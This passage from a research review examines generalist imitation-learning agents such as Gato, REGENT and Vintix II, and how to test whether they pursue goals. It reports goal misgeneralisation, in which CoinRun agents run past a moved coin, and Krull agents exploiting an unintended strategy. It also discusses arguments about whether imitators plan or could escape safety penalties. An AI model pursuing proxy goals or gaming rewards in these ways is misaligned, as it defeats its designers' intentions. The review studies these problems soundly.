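The team tested the method on five held-out Meta-World tasks, with 25 to 100 demonstrations per task, and on three held-out Atari games, with about 12,000 to 28,000 recorded steps per game. Retrieve and Play averaged 47% of expert level. The team also retrained JAT for comparison. It averaged at most 4% without demonstrations, and no version averaged more than 17%, even after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

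That comparison makes the larger model look worse than it should. One of the retrained JAT models averaged only 28% on the Meta-World tasks it had trained on, while the published JAT averaged 63%. The main fine-tuning method also made only three passes over the demonstrations, at a tenth of the original learning rate. A network trained from scratch for three passes averaged 0.4%, which suggests three passes were too few to learn much. So the experiment doesn't show that copying the nearest action beats fine-tuning done well.

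A lookup table can use demonstrations to get almost halfway to expert level on a held-out task, so a generalist agent that scores 47% with the same demonstrations has shown no benefit from its pretraining. Only the part of its score above the lookup table's is evidence of transfer.

With the most data, Retrieve and Play reached 82% on Ms. Pac-Man but only 18% on Pong and 5% on Alien. In Pong, a difference of a few pixels in the ball's position can change the right move, and a network trained on photographs probably represents such details poorly.

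### REGENT

REGENT adds a transformer to Retrieve and Play. Sridhar and colleagues trained it on a subset of JAT's data from 145 environments. For each recorded state, they retrieved the 19 most similar states from other demonstrations of the same task. The model receives these states, most similar first, with their actions and previous rewards, followed by the current state, and learns to predict the action. Unlike Gato, it is therefore trained to choose actions using similar cases.

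The final action is a mixture:

action = w · (copied action) + (1 − w) · (transformer's action), with w = e^(−10d)

Here d is the distance to the nearest stored state, scaled so that 95% of the distances in the demonstrations fall below 1. If the current state matches a stored one exactly, w is 1 and the agent copies the stored action. The copied action's weight falls to 61% at a distance of 0.05 and to 5% at 0.3. In games, where actions are discrete, the formula mixes the probabilities of the actions.

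REGENT averaged 60% on the same eight tasks, so its pretraining added about 13 percentage points over plain copying. With 100 demonstrations of each Meta-World task, it reached 83%, compared with 67% for Retrieve and Play. Most of that gain came from three tasks, especially bin picking, where the score doubled from 33% to 67%. On Atari the gains were small: 25% against 18% on Pong, 9% against 5% on Alien and 86% against 82% on Ms. Pac-Man. The averages leave out two other held-out games, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, which have episodes about ten times as long as Pong's. Every method struggled on both games.

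REGENT also depends heavily on copying. Without the copied action in the mixture, the model performed at random level in new environments. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the mixture makes learning easier because the transformer only has to learn how to correct the copied action.

When the team gave the retrained JAT models the same retrieved states as REGENT in place of their usual history, the average rose from 2% to 17% for one model and from 4% to 13% for the other. Better-chosen examples therefore helped even models that had not been trained to use them, though not on Atari. But REGENT did far better with the same examples, so Gato's short window was probably not its only problem. REGENT's input covers only 20 states, which suggests that a short window can be enough if its contents are relevant.

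The team stopped training REGENT after one pass through the data because further training made it worse at adapting. This may be because a model that has memorised its training tasks no longer needs the examples.

REGENT also retrieves demonstrations on its training tasks. On these tasks, it averaged 82% on Meta-World, compared with 63% for the published JAT, but only 51% on BabyAI, compared with 86% for JAT. Straight-line distance may be a poor way to find similar situations in BabyAI, where the observation includes a written instruction. REGENT's averages are approximate because the published list gives identical scores to many groups of similarly named tasks, which looks like a copying error.

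REGENT failed to control new bodies. It averaged 1% on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated runners left out of its training, while Retrieve and Play averaged 16%. Judging from the formula, this may be because a moving body soon drifts away from the recorded states, which lowers w and shifts control to a transformer that was never trained on that body. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations, REGENT reached 34% on HalfCheetah but only 12% on Hopper, where Retrieve and Play reached 25%.

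Sridhar and colleagues also prove a bound for tasks with discrete actions. Over H steps, with at most one point of reward per step, REGENT falls short of the expert by at most

H² · (1 − e^(−10D))

where D is the distance from the most isolated possible state to its nearest demonstration. This is the quadratic bound for imitation again, with coverage of the task in place of the error rate. It correctly predicts that more demonstrations help, but in a 100-step task it guarantees something only if D is below about 0.001. Few sets of demonstrations could cover a task that densely.

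In a separate experiment on Procgen, the team compared REGENT with MTT, an earlier transformer that takes whole demonstrations as input. Given four demonstrations of each of four unseen games, REGENT beat MTT's best published score in all four games, and Retrieve and Play beat it in three. On Plunder, REGENT earned 12.3 points, Retrieve and Play 8.3 and MTT 2.5. However, MTT's developers had to stop its episodes after 200 steps, which probably lowered its scores.

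### Imitating a learning algorithm

REGENT needs demonstrations of a new task, so some other agent must already be able to do it. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts instead. Two methods use imitation to train a transformer to learn this way within its context window.

Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). The co-authors include Parisotto, who had worked on Actor-Mimic and Gato. Their method imitates how an expert learned as well as what it eventually did:

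1. Train a reinforcement learning agent on each of many tasks, and record everything from its first clumsy episode to its last.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the preceding history, which spans several episodes and includes the rewards.
3. On a new task, start with an empty history and let the transformer act. Its own attempts fill the context, and the weights never change.

Suppose that in each training task one of two buttons gives a reward, and which one varies from task to task. The recorded agent tries both and then settles on the rewarded one. To predict the agent's later presses, a model has to check which button earned a reward earlier in the history, because the same guess won't work in every task. A model that does this can also find the right button in a new task.

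Gato's data also came largely from agents that were still learning. But its developers discarded the weak episodes, hid the rewards and did not present the remaining episodes as a continuous history, so Gato had no way to learn how its experts had improved.

Laskin and colleagues report that their model learned in context in several kinds of environment, including some with image observations and some with rare rewards, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. The method should also avoid self-delusion, because a learning algorithm, unlike an informed expert, chooses its actions using only its history. Its early actions therefore reveal nothing about the task that isn't already in that history.

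The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the order of events. As Polubarov and colleagues describe it, each training example has three parts: a query state, a set of past steps from the same task in shuffled order, and the best action in the query state. The loss is

L = − log π(a* | s, D)

where a* is the best action, s the query state and D the shuffled context. As in DAgger, an expert has to supply the right action for situations that other behaviour reached.

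If the model fits its training data perfectly, its output is

π(a | s, D) = Σ P(k | D) · π*_k(a | s)

The sum runs over the possible tasks k. P(k | D) is the probability of task k given the context D, and π*_k is the best policy for that task. Sampling an action from this mixture is the same as sampling a task from P(k | D) and taking the best action for it. Statisticians call this posterior sampling, a well-known way to balance exploring with using what one already knows.

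Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. With an empty context, the model plays each machine with probability 20%. If it tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that it plays machine 3 again falls to 8%. If it then wins on machine 1, it plays machine 1 next with probability 47%. It tries unproven machines less often as evidence accumulates, without a separate rule for exploration.

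The sum in the formula covers only the kinds of task that appeared in training, so the theory does not predict what the model will do on a new task that resembles none of them.

### Vintix

In January 2025, Polubarov and colleagues applied Algorithm Distillation to 87 tasks in four domains. Full learning histories are long and expensive to collect, so they made artificial ones from finished experts:

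action = (1 − ε) · (expert's action) + ε · (random action)

At the start of each history, ε is 1 and the actions are random. ε then falls gradually to 0, at which point the expert chooses every action. The scores therefore rise smoothly, much like those of a learning agent.

Vintix has 300 million parameters. It encodes each timestep as a single token, and its context window holds 8,192 tokens, enough for about 80 Meta-World episodes.

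Starting with an empty context, Vintix improved from episode to episode on its training tasks and eventually came close to expert level. On MuJoCo and Meta-World it beat the published scores of JAT and REGENT. This comparison somewhat favours Vintix, because the team measured it only after it had reached its best performance on each task.

However, rising scores do not prove that Vintix learned from its rewards. In every artificial history, the behaviour gets less random over time whatever the rewards, so a model could reproduce this trend by recognising the task and gradually removing the noise. The artificial histories also lose the protection against self-delusion, because the expert beneath the noise knows the task from the start.

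Vintix performed well on familiar tasks with small changes. On MuJoCo, it still came close to expert level when gravity was 10% stronger or weaker or the surroundings were more viscous, but it took more episodes to get there. It did slightly less well on Industrial-Benchmark, a simulation of industrial machinery such as turbines, when a setting that had ranged from 0 to 75 in training was between 80 and 100.

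Vintix mostly failed at entirely new tasks. It reached 47% on unlocking a door in Meta-World and 31% on opening a door inward in Bi-DexHands, a simulation of two robot hands. It scored no better than random on bin picking and worse than random on a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet handle significantly new tasks, and noted that earlier work had used far more training tasks even in toy settings.

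### Vintix II

The team's next model, Vintix II (April 2026), uses the Decision-Pretrained Transformer instead. It has 928 million parameters and a window of 4,096 steps, and Polubarov and colleagues trained it on 209 tasks in ten domains. They again mixed noise into the experts' behaviour, but this time labelled every state with the action the expert would have taken without noise. The labels therefore contain no trend of falling noise for the model to copy, so any improvement as its context fills must come from information in that context.

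Posterior sampling requires the model to sample from several possible actions, which rules out a squared-error output like JAT's. Vintix II uses a method called flow matching. In training, the program draws a list of random numbers x₀, mixes it with the expert's action a*, and trains the network v to predict the direction from one to the other:

L = ‖v(x_t) − (a* − x₀)‖², where x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · a*

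Here t is a random number between 0 and 1, and v also receives t and the transformer's summary of the context. To act, the model starts from new random numbers and moves them in small steps along the predicted direction until they become an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions.

The team tested the model in two ways. In one, the context held up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. In the other, it started empty and filled with the model's own experience. The averages below are plain means of the published task scores, which are only given to the nearest ten percentage points:

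| Domain | Held-out tasks | What was new | With demonstrations | Own experience only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | 5 | Higher values of one setting | 94% | 100% |
| MuJoCo | 11 | Gravity and viscosity | 95% | 98% |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 4 | Road layout | 95% | 98% |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 11 | Weather | 99% | 79% |
| CityLearn (home energy use) | 4 | Month of the year | 80% | 80% |
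| ControlGym (control engineering) | 3 | System to control | 100% | −83% |
| Meta-World | 5 | Objective | 58% | 18% |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | 6 | Puzzle | 32% | 33% |
| HumEnv (humanoid) | 3 | Pose or movement | 10% | 10% |
| Bi-DexHands | 5 | Objective | −16% | −38% |

The paper's total of 46 held-out tasks excludes the 11 MuJoCo variations. Of those 46, 24 are variations of training tasks that keep the same objective but change the settings, roads, weather or month. Vintix II did well on nearly all of these. Another 19 tasks, in the four domains at the bottom of the table, require something new, and Vintix II did much worse on them.

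The perfect score on ControlGym is less impressive than it looks, because the random policy can do so badly that a large gap from the expert barely lowers the score. On one aircraft task, the expert's return is −0.5 and the random policy's is −67,000. An agent with a return of −335, which is 670 times the expert's loss, would still score 99.5%. The −83% comes from a single task, based on the Schrödinger equation, where the model without demonstrations did far worse than the random policy.

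MetaDrive is a more convincing success, since a car that drives badly on a new road soon loses most of its return. But the model did about as well there without demonstrations as with them. By the paper's interquartile means, the same was true in eight of the ten domains. In these domains, the model either already had a suitable policy in its weights or failed with or without demonstrations, so it learned little from them.

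Results on CityLearn suggest that Vintix II may sometimes fail to use helpful demonstrations. The expert in CityLearn is a program that calculates the best plan for a whole month. The model matched this expert on the months it had trained on, but scored 80% on new months. The 2,500 steps of demonstrations cover each new month more than three times. If the simulated month is the same each time, an agent that repeated the expert's actions hour by hour should have scored close to 100%.

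### Demonstrations compared with experience

Meta-World is where demonstrations made the clearest difference. Measured by the interquartile mean, Vintix II scored 69% on the five held-out tasks with demonstrations and 14% with only its own experience. With demonstrations, the first Vintix had scored about 6%. These are the same five tasks that Sridhar and colleagues used, so it is possible to compare the methods with 25 demonstrations each:

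| Held-out task | Retrieve and Play | REGENT | Vintix II | Vintix II, own experience only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 33% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Closing a box | 58% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Locking a door | 58% | 73% | 100% | 60% |
| Unlocking a door | 53% | 65% | 90% | 20% |
| Inserting the hand | 27% | 62% | 100% | 10% |
| Plain mean | 46% | 61% | 58% | 18% |

Polubarov and colleagues report that Vintix II beat REGENT by 8.2 points, but they seem to have compared an interquartile mean for Vintix II with a plain mean for REGENT. REGENT is slightly ahead when both are scored by plain mean. The interquartile mean favors Vintix II because it leaves out most of the results from the two tasks that model failed. Vintix II was also trained on far fewer goal positions than REGENT.

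Vintix II was close to perfect on three tasks but failed completely on the other two, where even Retrieve and Play had some success. Both failed tasks require the arm to pick something up and put it somewhere else. Vintix II could do this in training tasks when it had demonstrations, but it apparently could not apply the skill to a new objective. Retrieve and Play doesn't need to understand the objective because it copies the nearest action.

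The model's own experience was a poor substitute for demonstrations even on some training tasks. Starting with an empty context, it scored 10% or less on six of the 45 Meta-World training tasks, including pushing a coffee cup and inserting a peg. With demonstrations it reached 100% on all six, so its weights contained the right behaviour, but its own attempts did not elicit it.

Polubarov and colleagues blame limited exploration and cite earlier arguments that adapting to new Meta-World tasks without extra information is unrealistic. Self-delusion may also contribute, because the training contexts contained noisy actions from an expert already trained on the task, whereas in these tests they contain the model's own guesses.

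The team also looked for signs of posterior sampling. They fixed a query state, sampled 100 actions from the model, and repeated this with progressively longer demonstrations in the context. The actions varied widely with no context and clustered tightly with 500 steps. Posterior sampling would produce this pattern, but any model that uses demonstrations to predict the expert's actions should also become more certain with more of them. A stronger test would use the model's own experience and check whether its uncertainty led it to try informative actions.

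Vintix II also scored 30% or less, with demonstrations, on five of the 12 HumEnv tasks it was trained on, including headstands and raising the arms. The model may need more data. It trained on fewer timesteps than it has parameters, while the recommendation from studies of language models is around 20 tokens per parameter.

Vintix II also cannot work in a domain with a new input format, because it has a separate input and output network for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions. One held-out Bi-DexHands task, passing an object from hand to hand, has a format that no training task shares, so the team recorded a score of zero without running the model on it. REGENT can accept new formats because it pads every observation to a common length, but its failure on HalfCheetah and Hopper shows that this is not enough to control a new body.

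## Behavioural evidence on whether the students pursue goals

A student can improve at a task, or even score 100%, without choosing any action for its result. Agents such as Vintix II, which can get better at a task as rewards accumulate in their context, look as if they are trying to succeed, but their improvement alone doesn't show that they are. Researchers can only tell by changing the task so that the usual actions stop working.

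### Two students and a moved door

In a made-up example, a grid has seven columns and five rows, and a wall fills the fourth column except for a door in the middle row. The agent starts at the left end of that row and the target is at the right end, so every recorded expert episode consists of six steps to the right.

Two students learn from these recordings. One, the copier, learns to step right wherever it is. The other, the planner, works out which moves lead to the target. Both reach the target in six steps every time, so both score 100%.

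Now someone moves the door to the bottom row. The copier takes two steps, meets the wall and pushes against it until the episode ends, scoring 0%. The planner still reaches the target, taking ten steps to go down two rows, through the door and back up.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a student pursues a goal. If some recordings had the door in the bottom row, the student could have memorised both routes. Even without such recordings, a habit of following walls until a gap appears would get it through the door. Failing is ambiguous too, because a student might be heading for the target but not recognise the new door. Giving the expert the same test, with its weights frozen, therefore helps to interpret a failure. If the expert also pushes against the wall, the student had no flexible behaviour to copy.

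Other changes to the task probe the same difference:

| Test | What changes | What a copier does | What a goal-pursuing agent does | Nearest evidence on the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | The usual path stops working | Keeps trying it | Finds another path | Vintix with slightly altered gravity |
| Moved target | The target is in a new place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new place | Block stacking, where positions also vary in training |
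| Changed reward | A different outcome earns reward | Carries on as before | Switches, if reward is its goal and it can observe rewards | Algorithm Distillation and Vintix II on new tasks |
| Goal against correlate | A cue that used to accompany the goal appears without it | May follow the cue | Ignores the cue | None found |

Nobody seems to have published a clean version of these tests on Gato, JAT, RoboCat, REGENT or Vintix. Reed and colleagues measured Gato's returns, its success rates and how fast it learned from new recordings. In their main experiments, they did not block a route, change the reward or put a goal in conflict with its correlate. Gato's input contains no rewards, so it could have responded to a changed reward only if the change was visible.

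Gato's high scores on the robot stacking task show that it isn't just replaying a fixed sequence of movements. The blocks start each episode in random positions, so Gato's actions must depend on where they are. But a rule such as "move towards the red block, grip it, carry it over the blue one" would also produce those scores, and following it doesn't require estimating what the movements will achieve.

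Fine-tuning gains also don't show whether the students pursue goals. The new recordings show the student what to do, and a student that only copies can learn new actions from them, just as one that plans can. Gato's success at stacking blue on green after fine-tuning shows that it could reuse its stacking skill, but not that it could work out how to use that skill for a new purpose.

### Measuring goal-directedness

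*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure that can replace some of this guesswork. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal.

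The assumed agent has a level of competence β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β rises it chooses better actions more reliably:

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · expected utility of action a in situation s)

MEG is then

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, k is the number of available actions, and the average is over the real agent's behaviour. In tasks with several steps, the expected utility includes utility from later steps.

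Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, so the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

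A variation on the example shows the difficulty with cloned students. A mouse that always goes right also scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is equally often on either side, the same mouse finds it half the time, no value of β predicts its moves better than chance, and it scores 0. The copier and the planner would likewise have equal scores in the original grid, because they behave identically there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it is measured. They suggest that intervening on the environment might separate real goals from spurious ones, and moving the door is such an intervention.

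"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as the agent's actions became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, even though the agent still played perfectly, because more policies did well by accident. Good performance on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a goal.

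The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the outcomes are the agent's own actions, any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so a robot that repeats a recorded dance counts as perfectly "directed" at the dance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right about which goal an agent "really" has, but researchers can still observe objectively whether an agent gets through a door that has been moved.

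Measuring MEG also requires running various policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. JAT's weights are public, so someone could try the calculation with JAT, probably on a simple BabyAI level before anything involving images.

### Goals supplied from outside

Some students receive a description of the goal in their input. If they adapt their behaviour to that description, this is the closest available evidence to the results of an experiment that moves the target.

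There is little evidence on whether Gato pursues goals. Reed and colleagues describe training prompts taken from the end of an episode as "a form of goal conditioning", but in testing the default prompt came from the start of a demonstration. In simulated stacking, that prompt covers at most the first seven of an episode's 400 timesteps and ends long before a stack appears. Different prompt structures also gave very similar results in preliminary experiments. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the short context, which is reasonable, but there is still no sign that Gato steered towards an outcome shown in its prompt.

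RoboCat's goal images are better evidence, because the model has to relate a picture, often from a different episode, to the scene in front of it. But without fine-tuning, the more narrowly trained RoboCat-lim stacked blue on green with one simulated arm but not another, and never on the real robot. These uneven results look more like interpolation between practised cases than a general ability to bring about whatever the picture shows. The robot could also have failed because it lacked the motor skill, and success rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

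The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's use of target returns is weaker evidence that a model pursues goals, because a model can imitate successful play without predicting the effects of its actions.

A student trained by Algorithm Distillation changes its behaviour because its earlier actions didn't earn reward, which meets part of the definition of goal pursuit. However, the first Vintix may only have reproduced the decreasing noise in its training histories, and Vintix II did poorly on held-out Meta-World tasks when it had only its own experience.

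A sharper test would reverse the rewards partway through. Suppose a student has discovered that the left of two buttons gives a reward, and the experimenter then switches the reward to the right one. A student that tracks reward should start exploring again, while one that has learned that agents explore first and then settle down would keep pressing left. If none of the recorded learners faced such a reversal, a student could fail this test even if it had used rewards properly to find the first button.

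### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Even the reinforcement-learned experts may not pursue the goals their designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen collection. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

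Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. It differs from an ordinary failure of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent can pick up the coin without seeking it, because the coin is often in the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding lava, monsters and dead ends. It did not seek out the coin and continued to the right, past it.

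Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way).
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, trained where keys were scarce, went out of its way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although it needed only half of them.

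Researchers can also be guessing when they say which goal an agent appears to pursue. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "run right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behaviour. To tell the two goals apart, the team made the end wall permeable. In 114 trials, the agent went through the wall every time it reached it, so "run right" fits better. But its critic rated the position just before the wall most highly, so the agent's policy and its critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

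In a gridworld, the team calculated how likely it was that a policy was heading for some square rather than following an arbitrary rule that assigns actions to situations. One policy kept going to the old location after the target had moved, and its probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9%. Another had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability was about 7%. An agent that fails a moved-target test can therefore still be pursuing a goal.

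More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In mazes, however, agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

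*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains theoretically why rare cases can be too weak a training signal. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 1% of the available reward on average, so training that only approximately maximises average reward may not remove the habit. The paper proposes minimising worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, and it can be large in those rare levels. In gridworld experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

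### Whether a clone inherits the wrong goal

Gato trained on recordings from all 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun. There seems to be no published test of what it does when the coin is moved, or of whether any cloned student inherits its expert's misgeneralised goal. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) trained students to imitate a strong CoinRun agent, but the aim was to study generalisation to new levels, and the description of the experiment mentions no moved coins.

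Suppose one expert seeks a coin and another always runs right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, the two experts can produce identical recordings, and a student trained on either set would be the same. Cloning can pass on the difference between two goals only through recordings in which the goals lead to different actions. Without them, the recordings don't determine which goal the student learns, and it might learn to run right even from an expert that was seeking the coin.

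Causal confusion can also lead a clone to make mistakes its expert didn't. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) notes that it makes it hard for a cloned policy to generalise to unfamiliar situations. Cloning could therefore add to any confusion the expert already had.

Recording the expert on levels with moved coins would help only if the expert goes after them. An expert that runs past the coin would teach its student to do the same, but Gato's return filter would normally remove those episodes, because a CoinRun episode earns 10 points or nothing. The remaining episodes would be ones where the coin lay on the expert's route, which fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level.

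An expert may also have little information about the coin to pass on to a student. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent trained by reinforcement learning does not represent the coin internally.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because Mediratta and colleagues have already cloned experts on all 16 Procgen games. One could train clones on recordings from an expert that seeks the coin and from one that runs to the right, with the coin in its usual place in some recordings and moved in others. Testing all the clones and both experts on levels where the coin has been moved would show which errors come from the expert and which from cloning.

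### Does imitating a goal-seeker produce one?

Without direct tests, much of the debate rests on argument. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger argues that a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should learn to approximate the process behind the decisions it imitates. If that process involves planning, a competent imitator should plan too.

Krueger worries that the imitator would learn the planning slightly wrong. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, while the imitator plans without that limit. Krueger also gives reasons for doubt, including that the imitator's mistakes may be harmless and that designers could choose models unlikely to plan, and is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

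This argument applies to some of Gato's experts more than others. The BabyAI bot plans, while most of the others are networks that turn an observation into an action without an explicit search. Reinforcement learning favoured actions that led to reward, but the finished policy may be no more than a set of good responses, in which case an accurate copy would be too.

Imitating a planner doesn't necessarily require planning either. The copier and the planner in the grid both reproduce the recorded actions, so they have the same cloning loss, and the copier is simpler. But if the recordings are varied, so that the start and the target can each be in any of the 15 squares on their side of the wall and the door in any of five rows, there are 1,125 layouts, and memorising a route for each is more complicated than learning a general method. That method could still be "go to the door's row, go through,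 then go to the target's row". It handles every layout without comparing outcomes, and it fails if there is a second wall behind the first. "Must seek the goal" is therefore too strong, though the claim becomes more plausible as the tasks become more varied.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) takes the opposite position about advanced imitators of humans. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating extremely poorly, which training penalises. Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model that acts like a person in most contexts but plans without limits in a few special ones would be a strangely complicated explanation of human behaviour.

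They also deny that a planning routine inside an imitator would act on its own plans. An imitator predicting a person who is organising the manufacture of computers might contain a routine that works out which emails the person should send. But the routine's output is a prediction within a larger calculation, and the argument that such a routine would exist gives no reason to think it would send emails for its own purposes.

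*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and a colleague, supports part of this with a related theorem. Its imitator, unlike Gato, can hand control back to the demonstrator, and does so less and less often. The theorem, which is the paper's main result, limits how likely an event can become with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

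The safety argument also depends on what the student imitates. Reinforcement-learned experts have no experience of living among people, and they sometimes find strategies nobody intended, as when the Krull agents deliberately lost a life. A student that imitates them faithfully will reproduce those strategies too.

Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match its target exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target. Gato is ordinarily in this position on the standard Atari games, where it averaged 31% of expert level. For a small game-playing agent, the result is mostly clumsy play. But a student that resembles a harmless expert in the recorded situations won't necessarily be harmless in others.

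Developers of many newer systems also continue training with reinforcement learning after cloning, and often add a penalty for moving too far from the imitating model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty is no longer reliable when the imitating model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, meaning one that weighs the possible explanations of the behaviour it has seen. Any safety that pure imitation provides may therefore be lost in the later training, which matters for agents like SEAgent and GEA because they owe part of their performance to reinforcement learning.

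Finally, a student like Gato imitates hundreds of agents with different goals, which is a good reason to doubt that it has a lasting goal that it carries from task to task. Gato keeps the ball from getting past it in Pong and stacks blocks in the robot task, and nothing in its training leads it to prefer one outcome to the other. It could still pursue a goal within each task, just as a taxi driver has a destination on each trip even though the address changes with every passenger. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar allowance for agents that take instructions. Their measure has to include the instruction among the relevant variables, or it won't capture how consistently such an agent follows instructions.

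### The 2022 debate over Gato

When Gato appeared in May 2022, readers on AI safety forums disagreed about whether it was an agent in any interesting sense. Some saw an early form of artificial general intelligence, because one network did hundreds of tasks that did not seem to disrupt one another. Others thought the word "generalist" had caused unnecessary alarm.

One critic compared Gato to a folder containing all the expert models, plus a script that uses the prompt to choose which to run. Another guessed that Gato recognises each domain from the form of its input and uses behaviour learned more or less separately for that domain, with no shared core that plans.

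Comparing Gato to a folder of separate models is useful but too strong. Pretraining on the full mixture helped Gato learn the held-out cartpole and assembly tasks better than pretraining on their own domains alone, a benefit that separate models would not provide. Defenders also pointed out that such a folder isn't always available, because an expert may no longer exist or may need information that only a simulator can provide, as the teacher of the stacking policy did. Neither point shows that Gato pursues goals. Shared knowledge of how simulated bodies move would also help a model that only copies its experts.

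A more direct exchange was about whether Gato could imagine the results of different actions before choosing one. A sceptic said that it only mimics, while others asked why a model trained to predict sequences couldn't also predict what would happen next. In the control tasks, Gato wasn't trained to predict observations because its loss left them out, although it might still have learned something about consequences because this helps to predict actions. The case for prediction is stronger for RoboCat, which also learned to predict future camera images, but a model that can predict consequences doesn't necessarily use those predictions to choose actions.

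The critics' and defenders' predictions about scale are still partly unresolved. Defenders expected transfer to increase with larger models and more tasks. Later robot models do show useful transfer, but the experiments mostly measured success on new tasks, so they provide much more evidence about Gato's generality than about its goals.

Reed and colleagues warned that transfer between domains could have undesirable results if a behaviour such as fighting in an arcade game carried over to the wrong context. They also warned that people may treat a physical robot as if it were human and trust it too much when it malfunctions.

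"A Generalist Agent" reports no case of a robot using fighting behaviour learned from games, and its Boxing experiment found no benefit from transfer even between Atari games. JAT's apparent confusion of Meta-World tasks is a milder example of behaviour carrying over to the wrong task. This can happen without a goal carrying over, and a robot arm that merely repeats a movement from another task can still knock something over. To test whether the arm was pursuing the other task's goal, one would have to block that movement and see whether the arm found another way to achieve the goal.

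## Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also look for goals by examining what a network computes. An agent that pursues a goal probably represents something about the intended outcome before it acts. Researchers can search for that representation, change it, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, distinguishes it from behavioural evaluation, which is based only on a model's outputs.

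### What Gato's developers looked at

Reed and colleagues published two analyses of Gato's internals. One mapped the attention weights of selected heads in the first layer (a head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel). In Breakout and robot stacking, the weights followed the objects and regions that mattered for the task.

Another analysis compared Gato's activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input, across 11 tasks. For each task, the team ran 128 tokens from each of 100 episodes through the model and averaged the resulting vectors at layer 12, halfway through the network. They then reduced each average to a point on a two-dimensional map. Points from the same task formed clusters, and tasks from the same domain lay close together. Even the held-out cartpole task formed its own cluster, next to another Control Suite task.

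Neither analysis shows that Gato has a goal. Even a network that only copies its expert must locate the ball in Breakout, and attention weights show which inputs a network draws on but not how it uses them. The clusters show that Gato processes different tasks differently, but the tasks also look different, so a network that only sorted its inputs by appearance could produce the same clusters. Averaging over 128 tokens also removes most of the step-by-step detail in which a plan might appear.

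Evidence from attention is just as inconclusive for Decision Transformers, which receive a target return as input. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) examined one that controlled a simulated robot and found that it placed little attention on the target and that its actual returns differed greatly from the target.

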